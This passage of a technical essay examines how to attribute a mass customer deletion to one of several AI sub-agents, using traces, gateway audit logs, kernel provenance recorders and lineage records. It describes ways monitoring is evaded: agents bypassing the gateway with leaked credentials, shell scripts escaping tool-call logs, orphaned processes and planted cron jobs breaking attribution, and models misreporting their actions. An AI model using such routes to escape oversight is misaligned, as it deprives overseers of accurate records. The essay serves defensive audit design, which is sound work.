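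A company that does want the text can put it directly on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to cases such as testing before release, where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span.

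Separate storage can help investigators because B's conversation could survive even if its span was not kept. An instrumentation that supports a custom upload function should call it for every span, including those the tracing system has decided not to keep. But the reference to the text was on the missing span, so the company would also need to have stored an identifier with the text. The upload function could do this because it receives the span. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write the references, so vendors may do it differently.

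The stored text may not match what the model received. An instrumentation may let users filter or shorten messages, and the upload function may modify them. If the spans also contain the messages, OpenTelemetry recommends recording the modified version there. Companies can use these features to remove customers' personal details, but an investigator needs to know which changes the company made before treating the text as B's exact input.

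### Names that change after the record is written

The conventions are still unfinished. In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed their status as "Development". OpenTelemetry then moved them from its main collection to a separate repository created on 5 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). OpenTelemetry's *Moved* now links to that repository and warns that the old page is no longer maintained. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the move came in June so that the conventions could develop at their own pace, and on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release.

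Several changes between versions 1.37 and 1.41 affect what an investigator can search for:

| Version | Change | Consequence for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` | A search under the new name misses older spans |
| 1.37 | Lists of messages replaced a separate event for each message | Conversations are in different places before and after the change |
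| 1.40 | `gen_ai.agent.version` appeared | Older spans may not show which version of an agent ran |
| 1.41 | `invoke_agent` split into client and internal forms | The two forms have different attributes |
| 1.41 | `invoke_workflow` appeared | Older traces show groups of agents in other ways, if at all |

The split in version 1.41 also removed `gen_ai.response.id`, the identifier of a model's reply, from the attributes OpenTelemetry recommends on the `invoke_agent` span. The removal makes sense because an agent's run usually contains many replies. But anyone who wants to give that identifier to the model provider and ask for the matching log now has to find it on a span for a single model call.

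Installing a newer version of the software doesn't necessarily change the names, because OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentations that use version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep emitting the old names by default. A user can replace them with the latest names by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Two services in the same company can therefore use different names at the same time, and the names in a single service's records can change partway through a month.

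If a dispute over the deleted customers reaches a court a year later, the spans from 3 March will still have the attribute names in use on that day, but the company's search tools will probably use newer ones. A query for the current name might return no spans for B, which could make it look as though B never ran. Traceloop, which makes an instrumentation library for AI applications, warns about the same problem in a migration guide and tells users to update any queries, alerts and processing rules that filter on the renamed attributes. An archive would also need a way to search for names the company no longer uses.

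Software can convert some of the differences. Datadog's *Open Source Hub* reports that OpenTelemetry's collector program gained a "normalizer" for generative AI telemetry in May 2026. Conversion can restore a renamed attribute such as `gen_ai.system`, but it can't supply an agent version or customer number that nobody recorded. Telemetry can also include a schema URL, an address that identifies the version of the conventions in use. The front page of OpenTelemetry's new repository had only "TODO" under the schema URL heading. Until a release supplies a URL, a company can store its instrumentation version and a copy of the attribute definitions with the archived spans, so that later readers know which names to search for.

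## The case for a separate and complete audit record

The investigator could answer most of their questions about B from a trace if the company had kept every span and switched on argument recording. Audit records shouldn't depend on either choice, and a component that the agent doesn't control should write them. Nian and colleagues would record tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and the delegation of work.

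Control over the log matters because each harness in the example ran inside its sub-agent's container, where a sub-agent that could run shell commands might have edited the harness's log files. The platform also deleted the container. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness write its records to a store the agent can't modify. It doesn't rely on the model's own account, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A stricter design moves recording from the harness to a gateway, a program that every call to the tool server must pass through.

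The gateway is also a good place to check authorisation. It needs the caller's identity, the credential and the arguments to decide whether a call may proceed, and these make up most of an audit entry. It handles refused calls too, which never reach the database log. *Mandato* (2026) describes such a gateway for MCP. The gateway checks each call against a digitally signed "mandate" and logs every permission and refusal with the evidence for it. The mandate sets out which tools an agent may use, with what arguments, for how long and on whose behalf. The quantitative evaluation, including a test of whether the log is complete, was still only planned.

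### What an entry contains

Suppose the company had put a gateway in front of its tool server. For customer 88213, the gateway might have written these two (invented) entries:

| Field | Before the action | After the action | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 20418 | 20421 | A gap in the numbers means that an entry is missing |
| Time | 14:07:21.96 | 14:07:22.41 | Places the deletion among other events |
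| Call | `call_9fT2` | `call_9fT2` | Joins the two entries, and leads to the model's request in any surviving transcript |
| Instance | `run_B_7Qm2` | same | Separates B from A and C |
| Parent | `run_orch_1Xc8` | same | Identifies what started B |
| Credential | `crm_agents` | same | Shows which access B used |
| Action | `delete_customer` | same | Shows what B asked for |
| Arguments | `{"id": 88213}` | same | Connects the entry to a line in the database log |
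| Decision | Allowed; approval `ap_55`, use 137 | same | Leads to the person who authorised the task |
| Result | none yet | 1 record deleted | Shows what the tool server reported |

The instance field needs a new value for every run. The gateway can fill it in only if B's connection differs from A's and C's, for example because the platform gives each sub-agent its own gateway token. Only the gateway would then hold the shared database credential. The database log would still list 412 lines under the same account, but each would have a matching audit entry that identifies the instance.

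The use count beside the approval comes from Shah and Kathrotia's design. An agent that retries a step, delegates it or resumes after a crash may act several times on one approval. If the employee had approved only one trial deletion, a count of 137 would show at once that something had gone wrong.

A company that doesn't want customer data in its audit log can store a hash of the arguments, which is a short value computed from the text that changes if the text does. The investigator already has 412 customer numbers from the database log, so they can hash the deletion request for each one and look for matches in the audit log. But anyone else with the audit log could do the same for every possible customer number, so an ordinary hash hides very little here. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for such identifiers, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keeping any full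 text that reviewers will need in a restricted store.

### Writing before and after the action

A log with a single entry per action, written once the action is over, has a weak point. If the recording program crashes after the database has deleted the customer but before it writes the entry, the log looks as if nobody had made the call. Two entries avoid this:

1. B's harness sends the request to the gateway.
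2. The gateway decides whether to allow it, writes the first entry and waits until storage confirms that the entry is safe.
3. The gateway forwards the request to the tool server.
4. The gateway receives the result and writes the second entry.
5. The gateway returns the result to B's harness.

If B's container disappears during step 3, the gateway can still write the second entry. If the gateway itself crashes, the first entry remains. The investigator can then interpret whatever is in the log:

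| Entries in the log | What probably happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| First entry, call refused | The gateway stopped the request | Whether B then found another route |
| Both entries | The tool server handled the request and reported a result | Whether the database agrees |
| First entry only, call allowed | B asked for the deletion, which may or may not have taken place | Whether the database log has a line for that customer |
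| Neither, but the customer is gone | The deletion bypassed the gateway, or someone removed the entries | The network address in the database log |

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes a harness that records three events per action: intent, call and result. The policy check happens between the intent and the call, and an irreversible action may wait there for human approval. The extra event distinguishes two cases that look the same in the table. An intent without a call means the request was never sent, perhaps because nobody approved it, while a call without a result means the request was sent but the response is missing.

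### When the log is unavailable

If the gateway can't save the first entry, perhaps because a disk is full, it must either refuse the call or let it through unrecorded. Refusing keeps the record complete, but a ten-minute log failure then stops every agent in the company. An attacker could also stop them by flooding the log with entries, a problem Shah and Kathrotia leave open. Letting calls through keeps the agents running, but it gives anyone who wants to act unrecorded a reason to break the log first.

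Whether the gateway should refuse a call while the log is down depends on the action. It should refuse deletions, because deleted customers may be hard to restore and a clean-up of duplicates can wait an hour. It could allow a search for matching addresses, which changes nothing in the database. If the second entry, which records the result, fails, it is too late to refuse that deletion, but the gateway can hold B's next call until it has saved the result. If B makes its calls one at a time, at most one of its deletions would then have an unknown outcome.

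Waiting for storage takes time, so a very fast log may not wait for its records to be stored. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds per audit record, but its records first go into a buffer that holds about 30,000. When the buffer is full, the oldest records move to storage at the next checkpoint. A buffer that size could hold all 824 entries for the deleted customers, so a crash on the afternoon of 3 March could have erased them all.

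### Five conditions for a verdict

*Auditable Agents*, the April 2026 paper in which Nian and colleagues set out their five conditions for an audit, also attaches measures to them. Applied to the database log that survived in the example, the measures show how uneven a record can be:

| Condition | Measures | The 412 surviving lines |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each | Good for the deletions: every one is there, with its customer number |
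| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount missing | Poor: no starts, retries or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules for which the record gives an answer | Poor: nothing shows whether a deletion needed or had approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain back to the person who asked | None: the chain stops at a shared account |
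| Evidence integrity | Four levels: unprotected, append-only, linked by hashes, signed | Depends on how the database team protects its log |

The measures help locate gaps, but they don't establish how good a record has to be. Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable if it reaches thresholds that each organisation chooses for itself, and they give no evidence on which thresholds would be adequate.

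They sort the available mechanisms by when each operates. *Detection* happens before deployment, for example when a scanner finds a tool that deletes records without logging the call. *Enforcement* intercepts and records actions during the run, as the gateway does. *Recovery* reconstructs events afterwards from whatever is left. They argue that a company needs all three, because a scanner can't observe a run that hasn't happened yet and recovery can't restore a field that nobody stored. Enforcement contributes most, because it is the only stage at which a program can observe an action and create protected evidence of it at the same time.

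The paper gives separate evidence for each of the three mechanisms. All of it comes from the group's own tools, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody tested the mechanisms together on one system.

The evidence for detection is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 as critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) tested the scanner on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, where it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Its raw counts can be much less reliable on a whole product. In a separate scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, reported in *Auditable Agents*, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that OpenClaw intentionally grants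 to its extensions.

More importantly, the scanner looks for security flaws and doesn't check whether a project logs its tool calls or which fields the entries have. Nian and colleagues argue that software with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project with dozens of such flaws could still have an excellent log, and one without any could have no log.

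For enforcement, the paper relies on the firewall from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026). The firewall intercepts each tool call before it runs and can allow it, block it or hold it for a person to review. Across 1,000 consecutive interceptions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for 5% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 1%. These times include extracting the call's contents, making a network round trip to the firewall, classifying the contents and evaluating the policy. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so an agent's user would hardly notice the delay.

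The paper doesn't list waiting for storage to confirm an entry as part of what it measured, and consecutive calls reveal little about hundreds of agents calling at once. The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Those figures measure how accurately it blocks calls, but they don't show how many actions it would record in a company where agents have other ways to reach a database. Its entries contain the immediate executor and the session but only part of the delegation behind them, so they might identify B without showing who asked for the deletions.

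*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where the logs are gone. Its method gives each agent a secret key. As a model writes, it chooses each token from many candidates with different probabilities, and the method shifts those probabilities slightly in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later test which pattern best fits each stretch of text. In experiments with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

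In a harder test, the method had to identify which agent had caused a failure from transcripts without the agents' names. It named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the hidden patterns, but was still wrong at least three times in four. With the names left in, the same procedures were right in only 33% to 54% of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in diagnosing the failure.

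The method would probably not have helped identify which instance deleted the customers. A, B and C came from one configuration, but each would have needed a separate key before the run. The surviving text might be as short as "duplicates removed", which is far too little for a statistical test, and a request to delete customer 88213 leaves a model almost no choice of words. The experiments also tested attribution of text, whereas the investigator has to attribute database queries. They did not cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge the pattern.

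### Recording who approved the agent

The gateway's entries refer to approval `ap_55`, but that reference is useful only if someone recorded what the approval allowed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting such decisions in the same log as technical events. An approval, an exception to a rule or a formal statement of compliance becomes an entry with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With this log, the bank can look up which version and prompts were live that day and who had approved them, instead of searching through configuration files and emails.

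Such a log might show that a manager approved the clean-up agent in January for merging duplicates, and that an engineer gave it the `delete_customer` tool in February without a new approval. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the order of entries doesn't prove a cause. The new tool would explain how deletion became possible, but not why B used it.

Their format alone could not distinguish the three sub-agents, because its entries identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, which A, B and C could all share. The instance would have to be recorded in the general "actor" field or the free-form details. *Auditable Agents* similarly criticises the scheme for covering events in the life of a model, such as the start of fine-tuning or a completed deployment, but not sub-agents or retries. The two kinds of log work well together if the gateway's entries refer to the approvals. Ojewale and colleagues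 built a small Python version to show that developers can add such a log with few changes to their code, but they didn't measure how much it slows a system down.

### Cost, duplication and bypasses

At 8.3 milliseconds a call, interception would have added about 3.4 seconds to the 412 deletions. Writing the record itself can take far less time. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 22.1 microseconds to record an action inside the harness, without a network round trip or a scan of the contents. Their records averaged 711 bytes, so two entries for each deletion would total about 0.6 megabytes. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that policy checks take less than a millisecond in a product that logs every tool call, though this figure comes from the company's internal tests. Storage becomes expensive at scale. Shah and Kathrotia estimate half a terabyte a day for a million runs with a thousand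 records each, and agents that work from screenshots need hundreds of megabytes or more for a single run of that length.

The objection about duplication is stronger. The company may already have the harness's transcript, a trace and the database log, all describing the same deletion. If its agents only changed one database, adding the instance to each query and protecting the database log might be enough. A separate record is more useful when agents act on many services, because it puts their actions in one format and includes the requests that the gateway refused. Shah and Kathrotia note that a company can send audit records through its existing tracing software as spans instead of building a second system, but it must then exempt those spans from sampling.

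Overlapping logs can also be checked against each other. If the database log has 412 deletions and the gateway's log has 380, the other 32 either bypassed the gateway or had their gateway log entries lost. A nightly comparison could have triggered an alert on 4 March instead of 12 March.

The most serious weakness of the approach is that an agent can bypass the gateway, and even a complete gateway log covers only what passes through it. If B had found the database password in a configuration file and connected directly, the gateway would have no entry. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the password out of the containers and configuring the database to accept connections only from the tool server. Every service that matters needs both protections.

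A log of tool calls also omits events inside the harness. The harness often shortens long conversations to fit a model's context, and this could remove an instruction to merge duplicates rather than delete them. In a test by Shah and Kathrotia with 120 faulty runs, a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while records of every transfer between context, memory and the outside world revealed 98.3%. They chose six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each, to match the transfers their own system records, so the gap would probably be smaller for a more ordinary mix. Still, a company that wants to know why B deleted the customer records needs log entries for shortened histories and changes to memory as well as for tool calls.

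Tools that run code are harder to cover. If B had a tool for shell commands, it could write a script and run it, and the gateway would record one call with the command as its argument. The script might then open hundreds of files or contact other machines without making another tool call.

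## The case for recording from the operating system

A script that B runs through its shell tool can bypass the gateway's log, but like any Linux program, it has to make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to open a file or contact another machine. A recorder in the kernel can log these requests whether or not the agent or its harness reports anything. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring built into an agent framework loses track of an agent as soon as it runs a shell command, whereas the kernel handles everything the agent does on the machine.

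Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that even an honest harness's record of B requesting a shell command doesn't prove the command ran. A recorder on the host provides separate evidence, and its log can outlive the containers. A sandbox that runs as a full virtual machine has its own kernel, so it would need its own recorder.

### Process trees

A process is one running program, and the kernel gives each process a number. Linux usually starts a new program in two steps. A *fork* copies the current process and gives the copy a new number. An *exec* then replaces the program inside the copy and leaves the number as it is. The kernel also stores the number of the parent, so a log of these events yields a tree. For a script that B ran, it might look like this (invented):

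```
2210  harness of sub-agent B
└── 2254  sh cleanup.sh
    ├── 2255  grep
    └── 2257  python3 merge.py
```

If process 2257 opened a file of customer addresses, the investigator can trace it back through 2254 to 2210, the harness in B's container. The log may also identify the container directly. In *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) tell containers apart by their namespaces, the separate views of processes, files and networks that the kernel gives each one.

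To identify the process, the record needs the machine and the start time along with the number 2257. The kernel has a limited range of numbers and reuses them after processes end, so by 12 March several other programs may have been number 2257. Every other machine can also have a process 2257. Containers have their own numbering, so the harnesses of A, B and C could each be process 1 inside their own container. CamFlow, the recorder that Pasquier and colleagues built, gives each process its own identifier and adds identifiers for the machine and for the period since the machine last started.

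Reused process numbers can also cause a recorder to mark the wrong program. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that marks every process descended from an agent. If it stores these marks by process number, it must delete each mark when the process ends, or an unrelated program later given the same number could inherit the mark. A second version of Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the kernel's own data about the process, which the kernel discards when the process is gone.

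A process's parent can also change. If the shell 2254 ends while `merge.py` is still running, the kernel assigns the orphaned script a new parent, often a system process such as `systemd`. A process list taken after that would show the script under `systemd`, with no connection to B, but a log entry written at the fork still has the original parent. Cui and colleagues warn that an attacker can create orphans on purpose by starting a detached process and letting the one in between exit at once. Their own tool, Agent-Warden, can mark the wrong process in this situation, because it passes an ended process's mark up to the parent, which by then may be `systemd`.

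### Tracking backwards from a file

A process tree shows which process started which, but processes also influence one another through files. A provenance graph includes both kinds of influence. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges point in the direction of influence: from a parent to its child, from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it.

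The standard way to search such a graph comes from King and Chen's BackTracker (2003). Suppose that the three containers had a shared folder and that B deleted every customer listed in a file there, `delete.csv`. The list was wrong, and the investigator wants to know where it came from. The host's log contains these (invented) events:

| Event | What happened | Influence | In the backward search |
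|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's harness starts a shell | A's harness → shell | Add A's harness |
| 2 | C's harness writes `phones.csv` | C's harness → `phones.csv` | Add C's harness |
| 3 | The shell starts a script | Shell → script | Add the shell |
| 4 | The script reads `phones.csv` | `phones.csv` → script | Add `phones.csv` |
| 5 | The script writes `delete.csv` | Script → `delete.csv` | Add the script |
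| 6 | The script reads `postal.csv` | `postal.csv` → script | Skip |
| 7 | C's harness starts a search program | C's harness → search program | Skip |
| 8 | B's harness reads `delete.csv` | `delete.csv` → B's harness | Start here |

The search reads the table from the bottom up:

1. Put `delete.csv` into an empty graph and go to the last event before B read it.
2. Check whether that event influenced anything already in the graph.
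3. If it did, add the source of the influence and draw the edge. If not, skip the event.
4. Go to the event before and repeat until the log ends.

Event 7 influenced only the search program, which isn't in the graph. Event 6 influenced the script, but the script isn't in the graph yet at that point. This is correct, because the script had already written the list when it read `postal.csv`. Event 5 brings in the script, event 4 brings in the phone list, and so on. Some influences last for a while, as when two processes share memory, so BackTracker also stores a cut-off time for each object and ignores any influence that began later.

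The finished graph contains two chains:

```
A's harness → shell → script → delete.csv
C's harness → phones.csv → script → delete.csv
```

A's script compiled the list using data from C. A call tree would not have shown the connection, because the data passed through files. The investigator would still have to read the files to find out whether the error was in C's phone numbers or in A's script.

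Real logs are much longer. After one break-in on BackTracker's deliberately vulnerable test machine, the log for 24 hours contained about 1.2 million events. The backward search reduced them to 9,825, and filters reduced those to 28, few enough to read in a few minutes. The filters removed files that nobody had changed during the period, small helper programs, and a few files that nearly every session touches, such as the shell's command history. Removing that last group is risky because an attacker may have used one of those files. Recording slowed a very busy machine by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of log a day.

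More than twenty years later, investigators still reserve the method for high-priority cases, according to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), which describes it as a specialised process and proposes using AI agents to interpret the graphs. *Minos* (2026) does this with four specialised agents that judge which events belong to an attack, and reports better reconstructions than earlier methods in 14 attack scenarios.

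### Dependency explosion

Backward tracking works poorly when one process runs for a long time. In an example from Lee, Zhang and Xu's *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, a user keeps an email program and a web browser open, and in 29 minutes visits 11 sites and receives 14 emails. One email links to a malicious page, from which the browser downloads a program that lets an attacker in. The search from that program leads back to the browser and then to 225 network connections, any of which could be the source. The kernel's log records the browser's inputs and outputs but not which input led to which output, so the search has to assume that every output depends on all earlier inputs. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

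Timestamps didn't help trace the file to its source. The connection closest in time to the download was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the moment the browser wrote the file.

The tool server in the example has the same problem. A recorder on its machine would show one process that received requests from A, B and C and sent 412 deletions to the database. In the graph, each deletion would depend on all three sub-agents, so the investigator still couldn't tell which one had requested it, just as with the shared database account.

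One remedy is execution partitioning. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found that all spend their time in loops that handle one event after another. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through such a loop as a separate unit with its own inputs and outputs. It also follows data that one unit leaves in memory for another, because a browser, for example, may queue a file to write later. In the browser example, the graph shrank from 354 edges to 23 and led to the right email. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made logs about 12% larger. On the tool server, each pass through the loop would probably handle one request, so investigators could trace each deletion to a single caller.

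The drawback is that someone has to prepare the programs in advance. BEEP finds the loops by observing a program in training runs and then modifies the program's binary code. *MPI* replaces the training with notes that developers add to the source code to mark high-level tasks, and reports cleaner graphs with less overhead.

Partitioning is unlikely to help with the harness. The harness also runs in a loop, but on each pass it sends the model a context that includes the results of earlier passes. If B read a faulty list at 14:03 and deleted a customer at 14:07, the deletion may have depended on the list and on everything else B had read by then. Splitting B's run into separate passes would remove true connections as well as false ones.

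A second remedy is to shrink the log. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* describes LogGC, which removes objects that have become unreachable, much as a programming language frees memory that nothing refers to any more. It reduces the space a log needs by a factor of ten without making investigations less accurate, but it doesn't identify which of 225 connections mattered. It could also delete evidence about short-lived agents. Every process and file in the containers had gone by 14:30 on 3 March, so a rule that treated them as unreachable could remove the entries the investigator needs, unless it counted a request to another machine as a lasting effect.

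CamFlow can record everything from the moment the machine starts. It records at the points where Linux already checks permissions, and it is meant for cloud providers, who would run the recorder and stream the results to their customers. That could give a company evidence from a host it doesn't control. Recording the whole system added 2% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel and 11% to the time needed for a mail server simulation. One operation in the Redis database became 22% slower. A customer can record only certain programs or folders, but Pasquier and colleagues warn that the record is then not guaranteed to be complete.

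Whole-system recording doesn't prevent dependency explosion. CamFlow creates a new version of a process in the graph whenever information flows into it, which keeps the order of events clear, but the graph still shows each output depending on all the process's earlier inputs. Pasquier and colleagues suggest adding the program's own log. If a program writes its messages to a special file, CamFlow attaches each message to the version of the process that wrote it. A harness could write "handling B's call" there, but the investigator would again have to trust that the harness's log is accurate.

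### Joining kernel events to model traffic

These older tools were not built for language models. They can show that a harness started a shell, but not that a model asked for it, because the request is in the model's reply, which reaches the harness over an encrypted connection.

AgentSight reads both sides. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. One set of probes copies the text of model requests and replies as it passes through the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then connects a model's reply with later events in three ways:

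- *Process lineage:* the event comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- *Time:* the event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Arguments:* a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and explains whatever looks suspicious.

On 3 March, such a recorder could have identified which sub-agent was responsible without help from the harness. It would have stored the model reply containing the request to delete customer 88213, along with the process that received it. Since each sub-agent had its own container, that process would have identified B. This method works only if the harness uses an encryption library that the recorder can read.

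Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on three cases. In one, a coding agent had to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In another, six sub-agents worked on one project, and a record of 3,153 events showed that some sub-agents were delaying each other by locking files. In the third, an agent kept repeating a failed web search. These cases show that the combined record can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight assigned an event to the right sub-agent.

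*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that AgentSight's method would probably miss. An agent adds an entry to `cron`, the program that runs scheduled jobs on Linux. An hour later, `cron` starts a script that gives an attacker control of the machine. By then the agent may have exited, the script is a descendant of `cron` rather than the agent, and the time window has long since closed.

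AgentLoupe labels each new prompt and has the kernel pass the label on. Child processes inherit it, files receive the label of the process that writes them, and a process that opens or runs a file takes on that file's label. A script that `cron` runs an hour after it was written therefore still has its label. To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe gives each new, independent prompt a new label that references the old one, so that one poisoned file doesn't link all later work into a single chain.

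In a test of the `cron` attack, AgentLoupe traced the attacker's connection back to the session in which the agent had written the script. In a second test, one session hid a command in an instruction file and a later session carried it out, and the labels linked the two. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would fail in both tests, but leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

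They did measure both tools' effect on speed, using the same kinds of task as Zheng and colleagues:

| Task | AgentSight, as measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, as measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The figures are averages of three runs in the first column and five in the others. An agent's running time varies between attempts, so small differences mean little. Passing on labels seems to add several per cent to the running time when an agent writes or compiles code, which is a modest delay for work that takes minutes.

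Agent-Warden follows files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's traffic. In its main test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. Each of the tool's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of processor. This is good evidence that the mechanism is reliable, but every run used the same prepared scenario. The tool slowed its test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. Its marks on files can disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory, and a job that read the file after that would look unrelated to the agent.

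### Shared processes and remote tools

The investigator could identify B from the host's log because each sub-agent had its own container. Many harnesses run several sub-agents inside one process, in which case the kernel would record that single process as starting every script and opening every connection. Wong and Chen point out that matching this record to the harness's log by time can lead an investigator to attribute agent B's action to agent A. They consider a false attribution potentially more damaging than an admitted gap.

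Their tool, ExecWeave, therefore links a command in the agent's log to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits. If B and C both ran `python3 merge.py` at about the same time, it would draw no link. Tests confirmed this behavior but also showed that the tool could still draw a wrong link. If the recorder missed B's process and caught only C's, ExecWeave could link B's command to C's process because it would be the only match. Its portable recorder checks the system at intervals, so it can miss processes that start and end between checks. That recorder also slowed the workloads, with a median increase in running time of between 62% and 409%, depending on the workload.

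AgentLoupe labels the thread and the connection that carry a prompt. Both are smaller units than a process, so the labels might separate two sub-agents in one process if each had its own thread. However, a harness can also handle all of its sub-agents in one thread. Neither of AgentLoupe's two tests involved sub-agents working in parallel.

A remote tool creates a different gap. When B asked the tool server to delete a customer, the kernel on B's host recorded data leaving through a network connection, but the deletion took place on other machines. CamFlow can match the packets one machine sends with those another receives, using their addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers, but both machines need the recorder. If equipment between them rewrites the addresses, the investigator may have to match packets by content, time or approximate length. Even a perfect match only traces the request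 to the tool server, where dependency explosion begins again unless someone has partitioned that program. If an outside vendor runs the tool server, the company can't install a recorder there.

On the local machine, Agent-Warden also doesn't record data that programs exchange through memory-mapped files, or requests made through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface that lets a program submit many operations at once. An agent that gained control of the kernel could interfere with any of these recorders.

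The reason for an action is the hardest thing to recover from system calls. Bao and colleagues observe that whether writing to the `cron` schedule is harmless or malicious depends on the request that prompted it. Agent-Warden leaves out prompts by design, so it could show that B's process wrote a file but not that the orchestrator had told it to. AgentLoupe gets closer, but its labels are fairly coarse. In the `cron` test, all five of the agent's exchanges with its model belonged to one chain. The recorder might store the full text that B's model received before it asked to delete customer 88213, but system calls, like span links, would not show which part of that text led to the deletion.

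## The case for recording every spawn: lineage records for agents

When several sub-agents run in one process, no kernel event marks the start of sub-agent B, but the harness can record it because it has to assemble B's first input and give it tools. At that moment, the harness also has most of the facts an investigator will want later, including which instance asked for B. If it writes a lineage record at every start and sends it to storage outside the container, investigators can still trace which instance asked for which after all the instances are gone.

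A lineage record goes out before B does anything, whereas a crash can lose the span for B's whole run. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that makes lineage records hard to avoid. An agent can't start a child itself but has to ask the harness, which checks a ledger of the agent's permissions and refuses any request that exceeds them. Each child's name starts with its parent's name, so searching for an agent's name as a prefix finds all its descendants.

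### What the record contains

B's lineage record might look like this (invented):

| Field | Value for B | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | `run_B_7Qm2` | Separates this run from every other |
| Parent | `run_orch_1Xc8` | Leads to the instance that started B |
| Kind of start | Spawn | Shows what B began with |
| Previous run | None | Leads to the earlier run after a resume or retry |
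| Configuration | Hash `c41f…` | Shows whether A, B and C had the same instructions and tools |
| Model | Name and exact version | Shows which model B used |
| Credential | `crm_agents` | Identifies B's access without storing the secret |
| Host | `worker-3` | Shows which machine's kernel log to read |
| Start | 14:02:05 | Excludes B from anything earlier |
| End | 14:10:47 | Excludes B from anything later |

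The kind of start determines what else the investigator should read:

- *Spawn:* the new instance begins with only the task its parent gives it.
- *Fork:* it begins with a copy of the parent's conversation, so anything the parent had read may have affected it too.
- *Resume:* an earlier run's history continues in a new run, and the cause may lie in the old transcript.
- *Retry:* a replacement takes over the task of a failed run, which may already have deleted some customers.
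- *Handoff:* an instance passes its task to another and stops working on it.

The end time needs a second entry, and the program that writes it should first check that the process has stopped. In tests of agent command-line tools, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. If the end time came from that list, an investigator could wrongly rule out that instance as the source of a later deletion.

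Recording each agent's start takes little time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's harness, a record of one delegation took a median of 15.3 microseconds to write and averaged 530 bytes. The clean-up job had only four starts to record, compared with 412 deletions.

### From the deletion to the ancestors

Lineage records contain no deletions, so the investigator needs something to connect the two. Suppose that each sub-agent opened its own session with the tool server, that the tool server logged the session with every call, and that the harness kept a list of which instance held which session. The investigator can then work backwards:

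1. The database log shows that someone deleted customer 88213 at 14:07:22.
2. The tool server's log has the same deletion under session `s_61`.
3. The session list assigns `s_61` to `run_B_7Qm2`.
4. B's lineage record gives `run_orch_1Xc8` as the parent.
5. The orchestrator's record has no parent, but it refers to the employee's request.

A database can carry out the last two steps in one query, however many generations there are:

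```
WITH RECURSIVE family AS (
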